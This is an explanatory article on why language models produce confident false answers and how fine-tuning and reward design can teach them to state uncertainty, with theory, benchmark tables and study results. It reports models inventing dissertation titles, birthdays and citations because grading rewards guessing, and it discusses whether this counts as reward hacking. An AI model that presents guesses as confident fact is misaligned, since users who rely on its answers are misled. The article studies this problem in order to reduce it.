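# Training language models to express uncertainty where their knowledge ends

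## Completion confabulation and why models guess

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing and absorbs many facts in the process, though never all of them. When a question depends on a fact the model lacks, it will often answer anyway, in the same fluent and specific style as when it is right. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2002. DeepSeek's R1 gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. All three titles were wrong,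 as were the years, since the dissertation dates from 2001. None of the models searched the web.

A reader who did not check would accept any of these, since Kalai does work on machine learning. A companion test shows how little knowledge supported answers of this kind. The same researchers asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

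### What the term covers

Completion confabulation is a false but plausible answer that a model produces because it continues the text even where it lacks the relevant fact. The term is descriptive and implies nothing further about how the model works internally. Most of the literature uses the term "hallucination". *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), a catalogue of AI failures modelled on psychiatric manuals, uses "Synthetic Confabulation" and states that its clinical vocabulary is only an analogy.

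"Hallucination" is also a broader term than "completion confabulation". It includes cases where a model misreads a document the user supplied, such as getting the date wrong in a summary of a contract. Researchers call these errors intrinsic because they contradict the prompt. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The prompt contained all the information needed, and the remedy for such an error is to read or count properly. Completion confabulation is an extrinsic error, which contradicts the training data or the outside world.

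Completion confabulation is not lying either, because a lie requires the speaker to say something other than what they believe. Naboulsi (2026) makes the same distinction in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a study of invented references. Naboulsi argues that strategic deception would require a model to represent the difference between its belief and its report and to act on that difference, which a high rate of fake citations does not establish.

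In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false claim. When shown these claims separately, the two models could identify 67% and 87% of their own mistakes, respectively. So some false claims come from staying consistent with an earlier error, even though the model can recognize them as false.

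The word "confabulation" comes from neurology. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on the clinical condition, Hirstein describes a man retired for twenty years who, when asked about yesterday, says he was at the office doing the year-end inventory. Patients like him seem to believe what they say, and researchers broadly agree that they are not lying. Hirstein concedes that the field has no agreed definition. In his own account, memory or perception breaks down, and then the brain's checking processes fail to reject the result. Patients with damage to memory alone freely admit that they cannot remember.

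That last contrast makes the comparison useful here, because training a model to admit uncertainty is an attempt to add the check without restoring the memory. The part about belief applies poorly to models. Hirstein's definition requires that the person believe the claim and be confident of it, and a fluent sentence from a model is no evidence of either. It takes separate measurements to find out whether anything inside the model registers an invented answer as an error, or whether the answer is "ego-syntonic" in the way a patient's story feels right to the patient.

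### How a model learns to answer

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage teaches something different about what to do when a fact is missing.

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. The text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Formally, the procedure minimises the cross-entropy loss

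$$L(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,[-\log \hat p(x)],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat p$ the model's approximation to it. The outcome is a base model. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. If biographies usually give a date after "was born on", a model that matches the text well will put a date there too.

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically questions paired with good responses, and usually keeps the same loss. A developer who wants the model to say "I don't know" at certain points can write examples that do so, provided the developer can identify those points.

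Post-training is everything after pre-training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers to a prompt instead of copying a given response. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model trained on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In correctness-only reinforcement learning, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker compares the answer with a known solution and gives 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" therefore both get 0.

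A model's knowledge boundary separates the questions it can answer reliably from those it cannot. The boundary differs between models and is a matter of degree. For example, a model asked each question a hundred times might give Einstein's birthday correctly every time and a minor politician's birthday correctly only four times. The first question is inside the boundary and the second is outside. If the model answers a question correctly sixty times, its classification depends on the threshold the researcher chooses.

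### Why error-free text still produces errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model will produce falsehoods even if every statement in its training text is true.

Their proof connects writing to a simpler task, that of judging whether a statement is valid. Divide all plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Now make up a test: half the items come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The task is to tell them apart. Any base model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if its own probability for that statement exceeds $1/|E|$, and rejects it otherwise. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of test items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and $\text{err}$ for the probability that the same model, left to write freely, produces an error. Then

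$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta .$$

There are two ways the model can misjudge a statement. A falsehood that the model accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$ in the model's writing but a weight of only $1/(2|E|)$ in the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the writing error rate as to the test error rate. The true statements that the model rejects make up some share of the training text, and a calibrated model gives about the same share of its own output to statements below the $1/|E|$ threshold. Each true statement in that group can hold at most $1/|E|$ of the model's probability, so together they hold at most $|V|/|E|$. The rest of the share must go to falsehoods.

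The term $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the share of training text and the share of model output that lie above the threshold. Pre-training tends to make $\delta$ small, because whenever it is not zero, scaling all the above-threshold probabilities by a common factor would lower the loss. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it has a large $\delta$ and predicts text very poorly. The theorem therefore covers base models only. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system combining a lookup table with a calculator, and answering "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the work, also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

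Which statements will a model misjudge? Spelling follows patterns, so a good model judges it well. Birthdays follow none. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, and no quantity of other people's birthdays helps. Here the result takes a sharper form that depends on how many facts the training data contain exactly once. The reason is an estimate due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good: the share of items in a sample that occur only once approximates the chance that the next item will be one the sample never contained. Many one-off birthdays in the data imply many more birthdays that are absent from it. Write $sr$ for this singleton rate, $N$ for the number of training examples and $|E_c|$ for the number of wrong answers to question $c$. With probability of at least 99%,

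$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta .$$

If 20% of birthday facts occur once in ten billion training examples, the two middle terms lower the bound by less than one percentage point, so a calibrated base model should get at least 19% of birthdays wrong. The bound already allows for "I don't know" responses in the training text, so adding many of them does not remove it.

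Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, put the relationship to an experimental test. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts at a time and varied how many of those facts appeared only once. As that share went from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements climbed from about 0% to about 50%, roughly in a straight line. They also tried breaking the calibration on purpose. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut false statements by up to 40%, as one would expect if calibration is part of what forces the errors. In their tests on full language models during fine-tuning the reduction was significant in six of eight configurations. The direction of the theory holds up well, then, at least in small controlled settings. (The two reviewers named by the journal have the initials and affiliations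 of Kalai and his co-author Santosh Vempala, who proved the original bound.)

The birthday bound rests on the strong assumption that nothing a model has seen indicates which unseen statements are true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that the earlier version of the theory, taken literally, implies that a model can't discover anything. They relax the assumption for fields such as materials science, where known facts make some untested candidates likelier than others. In this setting, models trained on more one-off facts made more correct discoveries. Some guessing beyond the data is evidently useful, which is a reason to prefer a model that marks its guesses over one that never guesses.

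The count of one-off facts probably does not explain the opening example, in which three models got a dissertation title wrong. The later, peer-reviewed version of the argument appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It acknowledges that titles of publications are probably not singletons, since authors list their work on web pages and CVs, and others cite it. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. The paper attributes them to the model being a poor store for such facts, less reliable than a database filled from the same text. That explanation is compatible with the general inequality, which covers misjudgements from any cause.

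### Why grading rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues accept that post-training, which is supposed to correct the base model's habits, substantially reduces false answers. They argue that many remain because most tests of language models mark an answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability $q$ of being right, guessing has an expected score of $q$ and abstaining has a score of 0, so guessing is the better strategy whenever $q$ is above zero. A birthday picked at random is right one time in 365, so a model that guessed on a thousand such questions would get about three right and 997 wrong, and it would still outscore a model that declined every question.

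Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed grade in this way. The exception, WildBench, scores real conversations out of ten, but under its rubric an unhelpful "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations would get 5 or 6.

The 2025 paper offered this mainly as an argument. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the work, Vempala calls it "entirely theoretical". The *Nature* version adds experiments. One compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models first get each question alone, then with an instruction to make their best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

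| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini ranks higher when both are told to guess. The table also indicates that GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When it was free to abstain, about 43% of its answers were right. When told to guess, it answered a further 62% of the questions, but its total of right answers rose by less than 6 percentage points, so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was correct.

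In another experiment, run in February 2026, Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell for all four models, including from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 37% to 34% for Claude Opus 4.5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected this safeguard. But when the researchers rescored the same responses with a one-point penalty for each error, all four models did better with the safeguard than without it.

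Benchmarks favour guessing, but this does not by itself show that they caused models to guess, because a benchmark tests a model while training uses a separate reward. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks still influence training because developers choose data, methods and finished models by their benchmark scores. Training can also encourage guessing more directly. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives a model no more credit for admitting uncertainty than for answering wrongly, just as the benchmarks do. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also points to reward models trained on human preferences, which favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones because people do.

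### Two challenges to the incentive account

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive account outright. It argues that a language model has only statistical patterns in text and no access to the world, so it cannot detect that an answer lacks grounding. It therefore holds that the model "is not choosing to guess" and that no change of reward can fix the cause of the problem.

Models can sometimes detect that they lack grounding, so the objection that they cannot is wrong as a general claim. GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 identified most of their own false claims in the snowballing study. The signal these models use is imperfect and may be absent for some errors, but where it exists, a reward can train a model to act on it. Two other parts of the objection are correct. A reward does not supply missing facts, and "guessing"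 is a loose word for what a model does, although the mathematics does not depend on choice or intent.

Naboulsi tested for the effect of incentives and found only part of it, which raises a harder difficulty. The study preregistered its hypotheses and put 900 questions on case law, science and medicine to twelve openly available models, snapshots of three model families at successive stages of training. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training. Asking explicitly for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in the three original base models. These results fit the idea that post-training rewards answers that look well supported.

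The design also included a sharper test, in which some questions asked for real but obscure works and others for works that do not exist. A model that simply cannot retrieve the reference should behave the same way on both. If rewards are driving the behaviour, the rise should be steepest where the incentive to invent is strongest. Neither the twelve models nor an enlarged set of fifteen showed that pattern. Naboulsi's verdict on whether rewards are the cause is "possibly, but not proven", partly because a model trained to follow instructions could produce the same numbers just by supplying citations when asked. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether the inventions change with it.

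### Measuring confidence

An experiment of that kind needs a way to score uncertainty. So far, "calibrated" has described the probabilities a base model gives to pieces of text, which users never see. Users can see stated confidence, the probability of being right that the model writes with its answer (papers call it verbalized confidence). Two properties matter, and a model can easily have one without the other.

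Calibration, in this setting, is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Of all the answers a model labels 70%, seven in ten should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$ in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to group size:

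$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,|a_k - c_k| .$$

Discrimination is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score reflects both discrimination and calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. It is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better.

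Suppose a model answers ten questions, states 60% confidence in each answer, and gets six right. All ten answers fall in one group with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6, so the ECE is 0. The Brier score is $(6 \times 0.4^2 + 4 \times 0.6^2)/10 = 0.24$. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user identify the four wrong answers.

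Now let a second model get the same six right, but state 90% on those and 10% on the four it gets wrong. Its ECE is worse, at 0.1, because it is slightly too cautious in both directions. Its AUROC is 1 and its Brier score is 0.01. Almost anyone would prefer this model, and a comparison by ECE alone would pick the other. The Brier score gets it right because, when every answer in a group carries the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

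$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - c_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - \bar a)^2 \;+\; \bar a(1-\bar a),$$

where $\bar a$ is overall accuracy. The first part is miscalibration, the second is credit for sorting answers into groups of differing accuracy, and the third depends only on how many answers are right. For the first model these come to 0, 0 and 0.24. For the second they are 0.01, 0.24 and 0.24.

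None of these measures counts false answers, as Kalai and colleagues illustrate with two extreme cases. A model that always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong, and the worst possible calibration error if they are all right, even though it then never hallucinates.

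## Labelling what a model knows and training it on examples

The most direct way to teach a model to admit uncertainty is to fine-tune it on examples of doing so. Models differ in what they know, so the developer must first test the model on questions with known answers, then write the training examples based on its responses.

### From ten samples to a training example

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about the capital of Toledo District in Belize, which is Punta Gorda. The model tested, Google's PaLM 2-S, sometimes answered correctly and sometimes gave Belmopan, the national capital. A developer who asked a model this question ten times, with some randomness so that the answers could differ, might get Belmopan six times, Punta Gorda three times and Dangriga once.

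Scoring comes next. A program compares each answer with the answer key, either by matching text or by asking a second language model whether the two agree. Here the share correct is 0.3. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, call this number the expected accuracy, and they compared several ways of turning it into a target response:

- With a cut-off, the question counts as known if the share correct reaches a threshold. They set the threshold at 0.1, so the target is a right answer taken from the model's own samples, "Punta Gorda". At a threshold of 0.5 the same question would count as unknown, and the target would be an apology for not being able to answer.
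- With graded confidence, a known question keeps its answer and gains a prefix, such as "I'm about 30% confident". The prefix can also be verbal.
- With one example per sample, the question enters the training set ten times, three times with the answer and seven times with "I don't know".

The developer then fine-tunes the model on thousands of such pairs, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the response and ignoring the question.

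Ten samples give only a rough estimate. A model that answers a question correctly one time in ten will get all ten attempts wrong about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$), and a cut-off at 0.1 will then label the question unknown. Gekhman and colleagues collected 170 answers per question using ten differently worded prompts, for a total of more than 15 million answers. When they used fewer prompts, more of the questions they labelled unknown turned out to be answerable.

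### How the labels became finer

The earliest work of this kind labelled whole categories of questions. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. They divided the problems into narrow types by operation and number of digits, then labelled each problem with GPT-3's percentage accuracy on that type. They acknowledge that an easy problem such as 10 × 10 might get a low label because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications. Even so, training on about 10,000 examples left the model moderately calibrated on other kinds of arithmetic, though it could probably state only percentages that had appeared as labels in training. Lin and colleagues considered the supervised approach "less principled" than reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected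 score for reporting one's true probability. They used supervised training partly because it was easier to run through OpenAI's interface.

The following year, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, labelled each training question individually. They asked the model each question once and checked its answer against the correct one. The training example then gave the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. A single attempt cannot distinguish a question the model always gets right from one it gets right half the time. The method also allows only two levels of confidence, which the paper lists as a limitation. It nevertheless became widely used. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) adapts it to models that consult retrieved documents, where a question counts as unknown only if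 the model and its documents together cannot answer it.

*Alignment for Honesty* added the repeated sampling. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat 13B, an openly available model from Meta, on 8,000 questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA. In the table, "rightly declined" is the share of questions that the trained model declined to answer, out of those that the original model got wrong and the trained model still did not get right. "Answers lost" is the share that the trained model declined to answer, out of those that the original model got right.

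| Training | Rightly declined | Answers lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| None, but prompt permits "I don't know" | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Correct answers to every question | 0% | 0% | 71.5% |
| Cut-off at 0.1 | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Cut-off plus confidence as a number | 61.1% | 12.4% | 69.8% |
| Cut-off plus confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| One example per sample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

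Writing one example per sample produces the most abstention in both columns, as expected, because its training set contains far more "I don't know" answers than the others. The Toledo question, for example, contributes seven refusals under this method and none under a cut-off at 0.1. The rows with confidence prefixes are better evidence for graded labels. They use the same cut-off and the same refusals as the plain version, yet the model declines 11 to 13 percentage points more of the questions it would otherwise get wrong and loses at most 2.5 points more of its right answers. Yang and colleagues did not check whether the stated percentages were accurate, so they show only that the model improved at deciding when to decline.

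### Correctness or agreement as the label

Scoring by correctness needs an answer key, which is expensive for large or specialised sets of questions. An alternative that needs no key is self-consistency, the share of samples that agree with the model's main answer. In the Toledo example, however, the main answer is wrong, and self-consistency is 0.6 while the share of correct samples is 0.3.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues tried a version of R-Tuning that labelled training questions by whether the model's answers agreed with each other, instead of whether they were correct. They sampled ten answers to each question and marked the half of the questions with the most disagreement as unsure. They compared the two kinds of label by average precision, which is high when right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. The agreement labels did better in all six comparisons on ParaRel, a set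 of factual questions built from templates, but in only two of six on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The agreement labels also had an advantage unrelated to the answer key, because they used ten samples per question and the correctness labels used one.

In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of label on a much larger scale. They sampled twenty answers to each of about 560,000 questions and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict either agreement or correctness. An added output layer gives the prediction as a number before the model answers, so the model does not express its confidence in words. Averaged over test questions from the five sources used in training, agreement labels gave an AUROC of 0.712 and correctness labels 0.862. Agreement is a poor guide to correctness when a model repeats the same mistake,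 and the gap between the two labels varied widely across datasets. On TriviaQA it was small, with 0.862 for agreement and 0.890 for correctness. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, agreement labels gave 0.544, barely above chance, while correctness labels gave 0.840.

Agreement may be most useful as a first stage of training. When Ni and colleagues trained on agreement for all the questions and then on correctness for 1,000, the AUROC reached 0.844, compared with 0.734 when they used the same 1,000 correctness labels without the first stage. Two samples per question led to the same 0.844 as twenty, because training over so many questions averages out the noise in each label. A developer with a limited budget is therefore probably better off with many questions and a few samples each, plus a small set with reliable answers.

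### Refusing or hedging

Once a question has been labelled "unknown", developers still have to choose what the model should say. In the R-Tuning experiments, Zhang, Diao and colleagues trained some models to give the correct answer followed by "I am unsure", and others to replace the answer with a phrase such as "The answer is unknown". On ParaRel questions of the kinds used in training, the refusing version of LLaMA-13B answered 44% and got 87% of those right. A version given ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers answered every question and got 67% right. Over all the questions, the refusing model was therefore right on about 38% and wrong on 6%, compared with 67% and 33% for the ordinary one. If a correct answer earned one point, an error lost one and a refusal scored zero, the two models would score almost the same.

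Refusal thus removed most of the errors but also many correct answers. Zhang, Diao and colleagues chose the hedged format for their main experiments because it keeps every correct answer in the training data and gives the user both an answer and a warning.

A hedge's value as a warning depends on its wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 64% of the time after "I believe it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". Readers thus treat a strongly hedged answer almost as a refusal, but a mild hedge gives them little warning. Hedging has a clear advantage in longer replies because it can apply to a single claim. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) gives the example of a reply that says without hedging that Barack Obama is an American politician, then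 adds that he was born in 1961, "but I'm not sure". The paper calls a reply faithful if it states each claim as firmly as the model's confidence in that claim warrants.

Training does not guarantee that match. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) taught GPT-3 to add a hedge whenever the probability of its top token was low. Its hedged answers were right 74% of the time and its unhedged ones 83%, so a user who discarded every hedged answer would have lost mostly correct ones.

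### Teaching a model to invent

Much ordinary fine-tuning skips the labelling and trains the model on correct answers to every question, including those beyond its knowledge. Researchers had long suspected that this teaches a model to produce facts it has not learned. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by sorting questions into four groups according to PaLM 2-S's answers before training. The model's most probable answer was right under all ten prompts for the first group and under only some of them for the second. For the third group, that answer was never right, but random sampling sometimes found the correct one. For the fourth, the unknown questions, no sample was ever right. The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different proportions of known and unknown questions.

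The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, the model had picked up few of the unknown facts and they did almost no harm. After fifty passes it had memorised all of them, and the damage was large. In a run that used only unknown facts, accuracy on test questions from the best-known group fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end. The model was now giving wrong answers to questions it had reliably got right before. Across all the mixtures, a simple equation described test accuracy, in percentage points, quite well:

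$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of the training set and the two $N$s count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. Learning an unknown fact cost slightly more than learning a known one gained. The same pattern appeared on kinds of facts absent from the training set, so learning where obscure places are located could damage answers about who founded a company.

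Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation. When a model cannot connect a training question to anything it learned in pre-training, it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The best response that ignores the question entirely is

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

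where $s_i$ is the target response for example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. With cross-entropy, $P_{\text{unf}}$ is simply the mixture of responses attached to the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this mixture whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

They checked the prediction on Llama 2 7B by changing only the unfamiliar examples. In one multiple-choice run, half of these had the answer B and half had C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's answers drifted towards an even split between B and C. With TriviaQA they compared three training sets. The model trained on correct answers throughout gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The model trained to answer "I don't know" on the unfamiliar examples abstained more instead. The third set contained the same number of "I don't know" responses,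 placed at random, and the model trained on it abstained equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. A model therefore learns to tell the cases apart from the placement of the refusals, which is why accurate labels matter.

A second mechanism may also lead models to invent answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes work by Sun and colleagues in which the words of newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. Some inventions would then come from specific new facts turning up in unrelated answers rather than from a general habit of guessing.

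Gekhman's study tested only PaLM 2-S, but the harm also appears in another model. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 questions that Llama 2 Chat 13B already answered perfectly. After they fine-tuned the model on correct answers to all the training questions, about a quarter of which it probably couldn't answer, its accuracy on those 1,000 questions fell to 87.7%.

Developers can avoid most of this by stopping training early, or by dropping or relabelling the unknown questions. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown half of a training set with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Its accuracy on answered questions was still 61.8% after fifty passes, whereas the accuracy of the model trained on the original answers fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. At the early stopping point, relabelling cut wrong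 answers from 57% of all questions to about 22%, but it also cut right answers from 43% to about 36%. Dropping the unknown questions would have protected what the model knew, but it would also have removed the examples from which a model can learn to abstain.

### Labels that go out of date

A label describes what the model knew when it produced the samples, but fine-tuning changes the model. Yang and colleagues reflect this in their notation, which treats a question as known or unknown only to a specific version of the model. Once training has changed the model's answers, some labels are false, and the model has learned to decline questions it could now answer or to be confident about questions it can no longer answer.

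The R-Tuning results suggest that the shift can be large. LLaMA-13B answered 41.5% of the ParaRel questions correctly before any fine-tuning and 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang, Diao and colleagues took their labels from the model before fine-tuning, so many of the questions they marked "unsure" were probably ones the model could learn to answer during the same training, whether it gained new associations or only got used to the format.

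One solution is to keep the answers from changing. Lin and colleagues put GPT-3's original answer into the training input and measured the trained model's confidence in that answer, even if the trained model might now answer differently. Ni and colleagues froze the model's original weights and trained a small set of new ones to predict confidence, so the original model can still produce the answers. A developer who trains answers and confidence together must sample the model again afterwards to find out how many labels still hold.

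### The Gemma 3 4B study

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, April 2026) is a small but unusually strict test of much of this procedure, because Cacioli filed the method, the success criteria and the decisions that would follow from each outcome before collecting any data. The model was Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. When asked for a percentage with each answer, it gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, although only 57.2% of its answers to 1,000 held-out TriviaQA questions were right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activations reached 0.805 on the same questions, so the activations contained information about correctness that the model's stated confidence did not reflect.

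Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other TriviaQA questions and converted the number of correct answers into a percentage, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The model got 963 questions right every time and 729 wrong every time, with only 308 in between. Each training example was the model's most frequent answer followed by the percentage.

To avoid training the model on false statements, the registered plan also included a filter that kept a question only if the most frequent answer was correct. The Toledo District question would have been excluded, since the most common answer was Belmopan. The filter removed 893 questions, including all 729 that the model never got right. Of the 1,107 that remained, 87% were labelled 95%.

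The registered result was negative, and the outcome under the registered rules was "Stop". After training, the AUROC was 0.509, accuracy had fallen to 49.6%, and the model still gave near-maximum confidence almost every time. Cacioli attributes the failure to the filter, which had removed nearly all the low labels, so the model could achieve a low loss by writing 95% for every question.

He then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions with the same settings. The AUROC on the held-out questions rose to 0.774. It was 0.501 in a control run with the percentages shuffled among the questions, so practice at writing percentages alone does not explain the improvement. The model's confidence was practically binary, with 494 answers at 5% and 498 at 95%. The model got 22.3% of the first group right and 77.1% of the second. Discrimination had improved greatly, but calibration remained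 poor, with an expected calibration error of about 0.18 on these figures.

Accuracy fell again, to 49.7%. The drop was almost identical with and without the filter, so training on wrong answers probably did not cause it. But the drop does mean that the labels described a model whose answers differed noticeably from the trained model's. On 498 MMLU questions, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, and AUROC from 0.535 to 0.616. The model is unlikely to have learned enough from 2,000 trivia questions to raise its exam score by 23 points. The trained model also wrote its answers in a different format, which needed a different parser, and in the shuffled control only 66 of 498 responses could be parsed. Cacioli treats the MMLU gain as suggestive and lists the change of format among its possible causes.

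Cacioli compares the trained model's AUROC of 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten samples and concludes that training recovered about three-quarters of that signal. But his self-consistency score counts correct samples, so it measures correctness and not agreement in the sense used above. Because the score is calculated from the answer key, it predicts correctness almost perfectly, and no deployed system could compute it. The paper also reports that AUROC improved by 0.168 (95% confidence interval 0.132 to 0.203), but its before-and-after figures differ by 0.220, and it does not explain the discrepancy.

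Because Cacioli chose the second design after seeing the first one fail, and tested it on the same 1,000 questions, its success does not count as a confirmed prediction. The improvement is too large to be sampling noise in those questions, and the shuffled control is convincing within its limits. The result is therefore good evidence that this model, in this training run, learned to separate many of its right answers from its wrong ones. It is weaker evidence that restoring the low labels caused the improvement, because removing the filter also nearly doubled the number of examples and added wrong answers to them. A proper test would change only the share of low labels. The method has not been tested on other models, or even on the same model with a different random seed. Cacioli asks for a replication that registers the unfiltered design in advance, preferably on a larger model whose sample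 counts are less polarised and could teach it more than two levels of confidence.

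## Rewards for choosing between answering and abstaining

Labels written before fine-tuning go out of date as the model changes. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it scores the model's current answers. The developer needs an answer key and a reward that treats "I don't know" differently from an error, but doesn't need to sort questions into known and unknown. The simplest such reward gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer.

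### From a threshold to a penalty

If the model's answer has probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward for giving it is

$$q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)\,q - \lambda .$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is worthwhile only when $q$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A developer will usually start from the other end, with a threshold $t$, the lowest chance of being right at which an answer is acceptable. Setting $t = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and solving for the penalty gives

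$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}, \qquad \text{expected reward for answering} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}.$$

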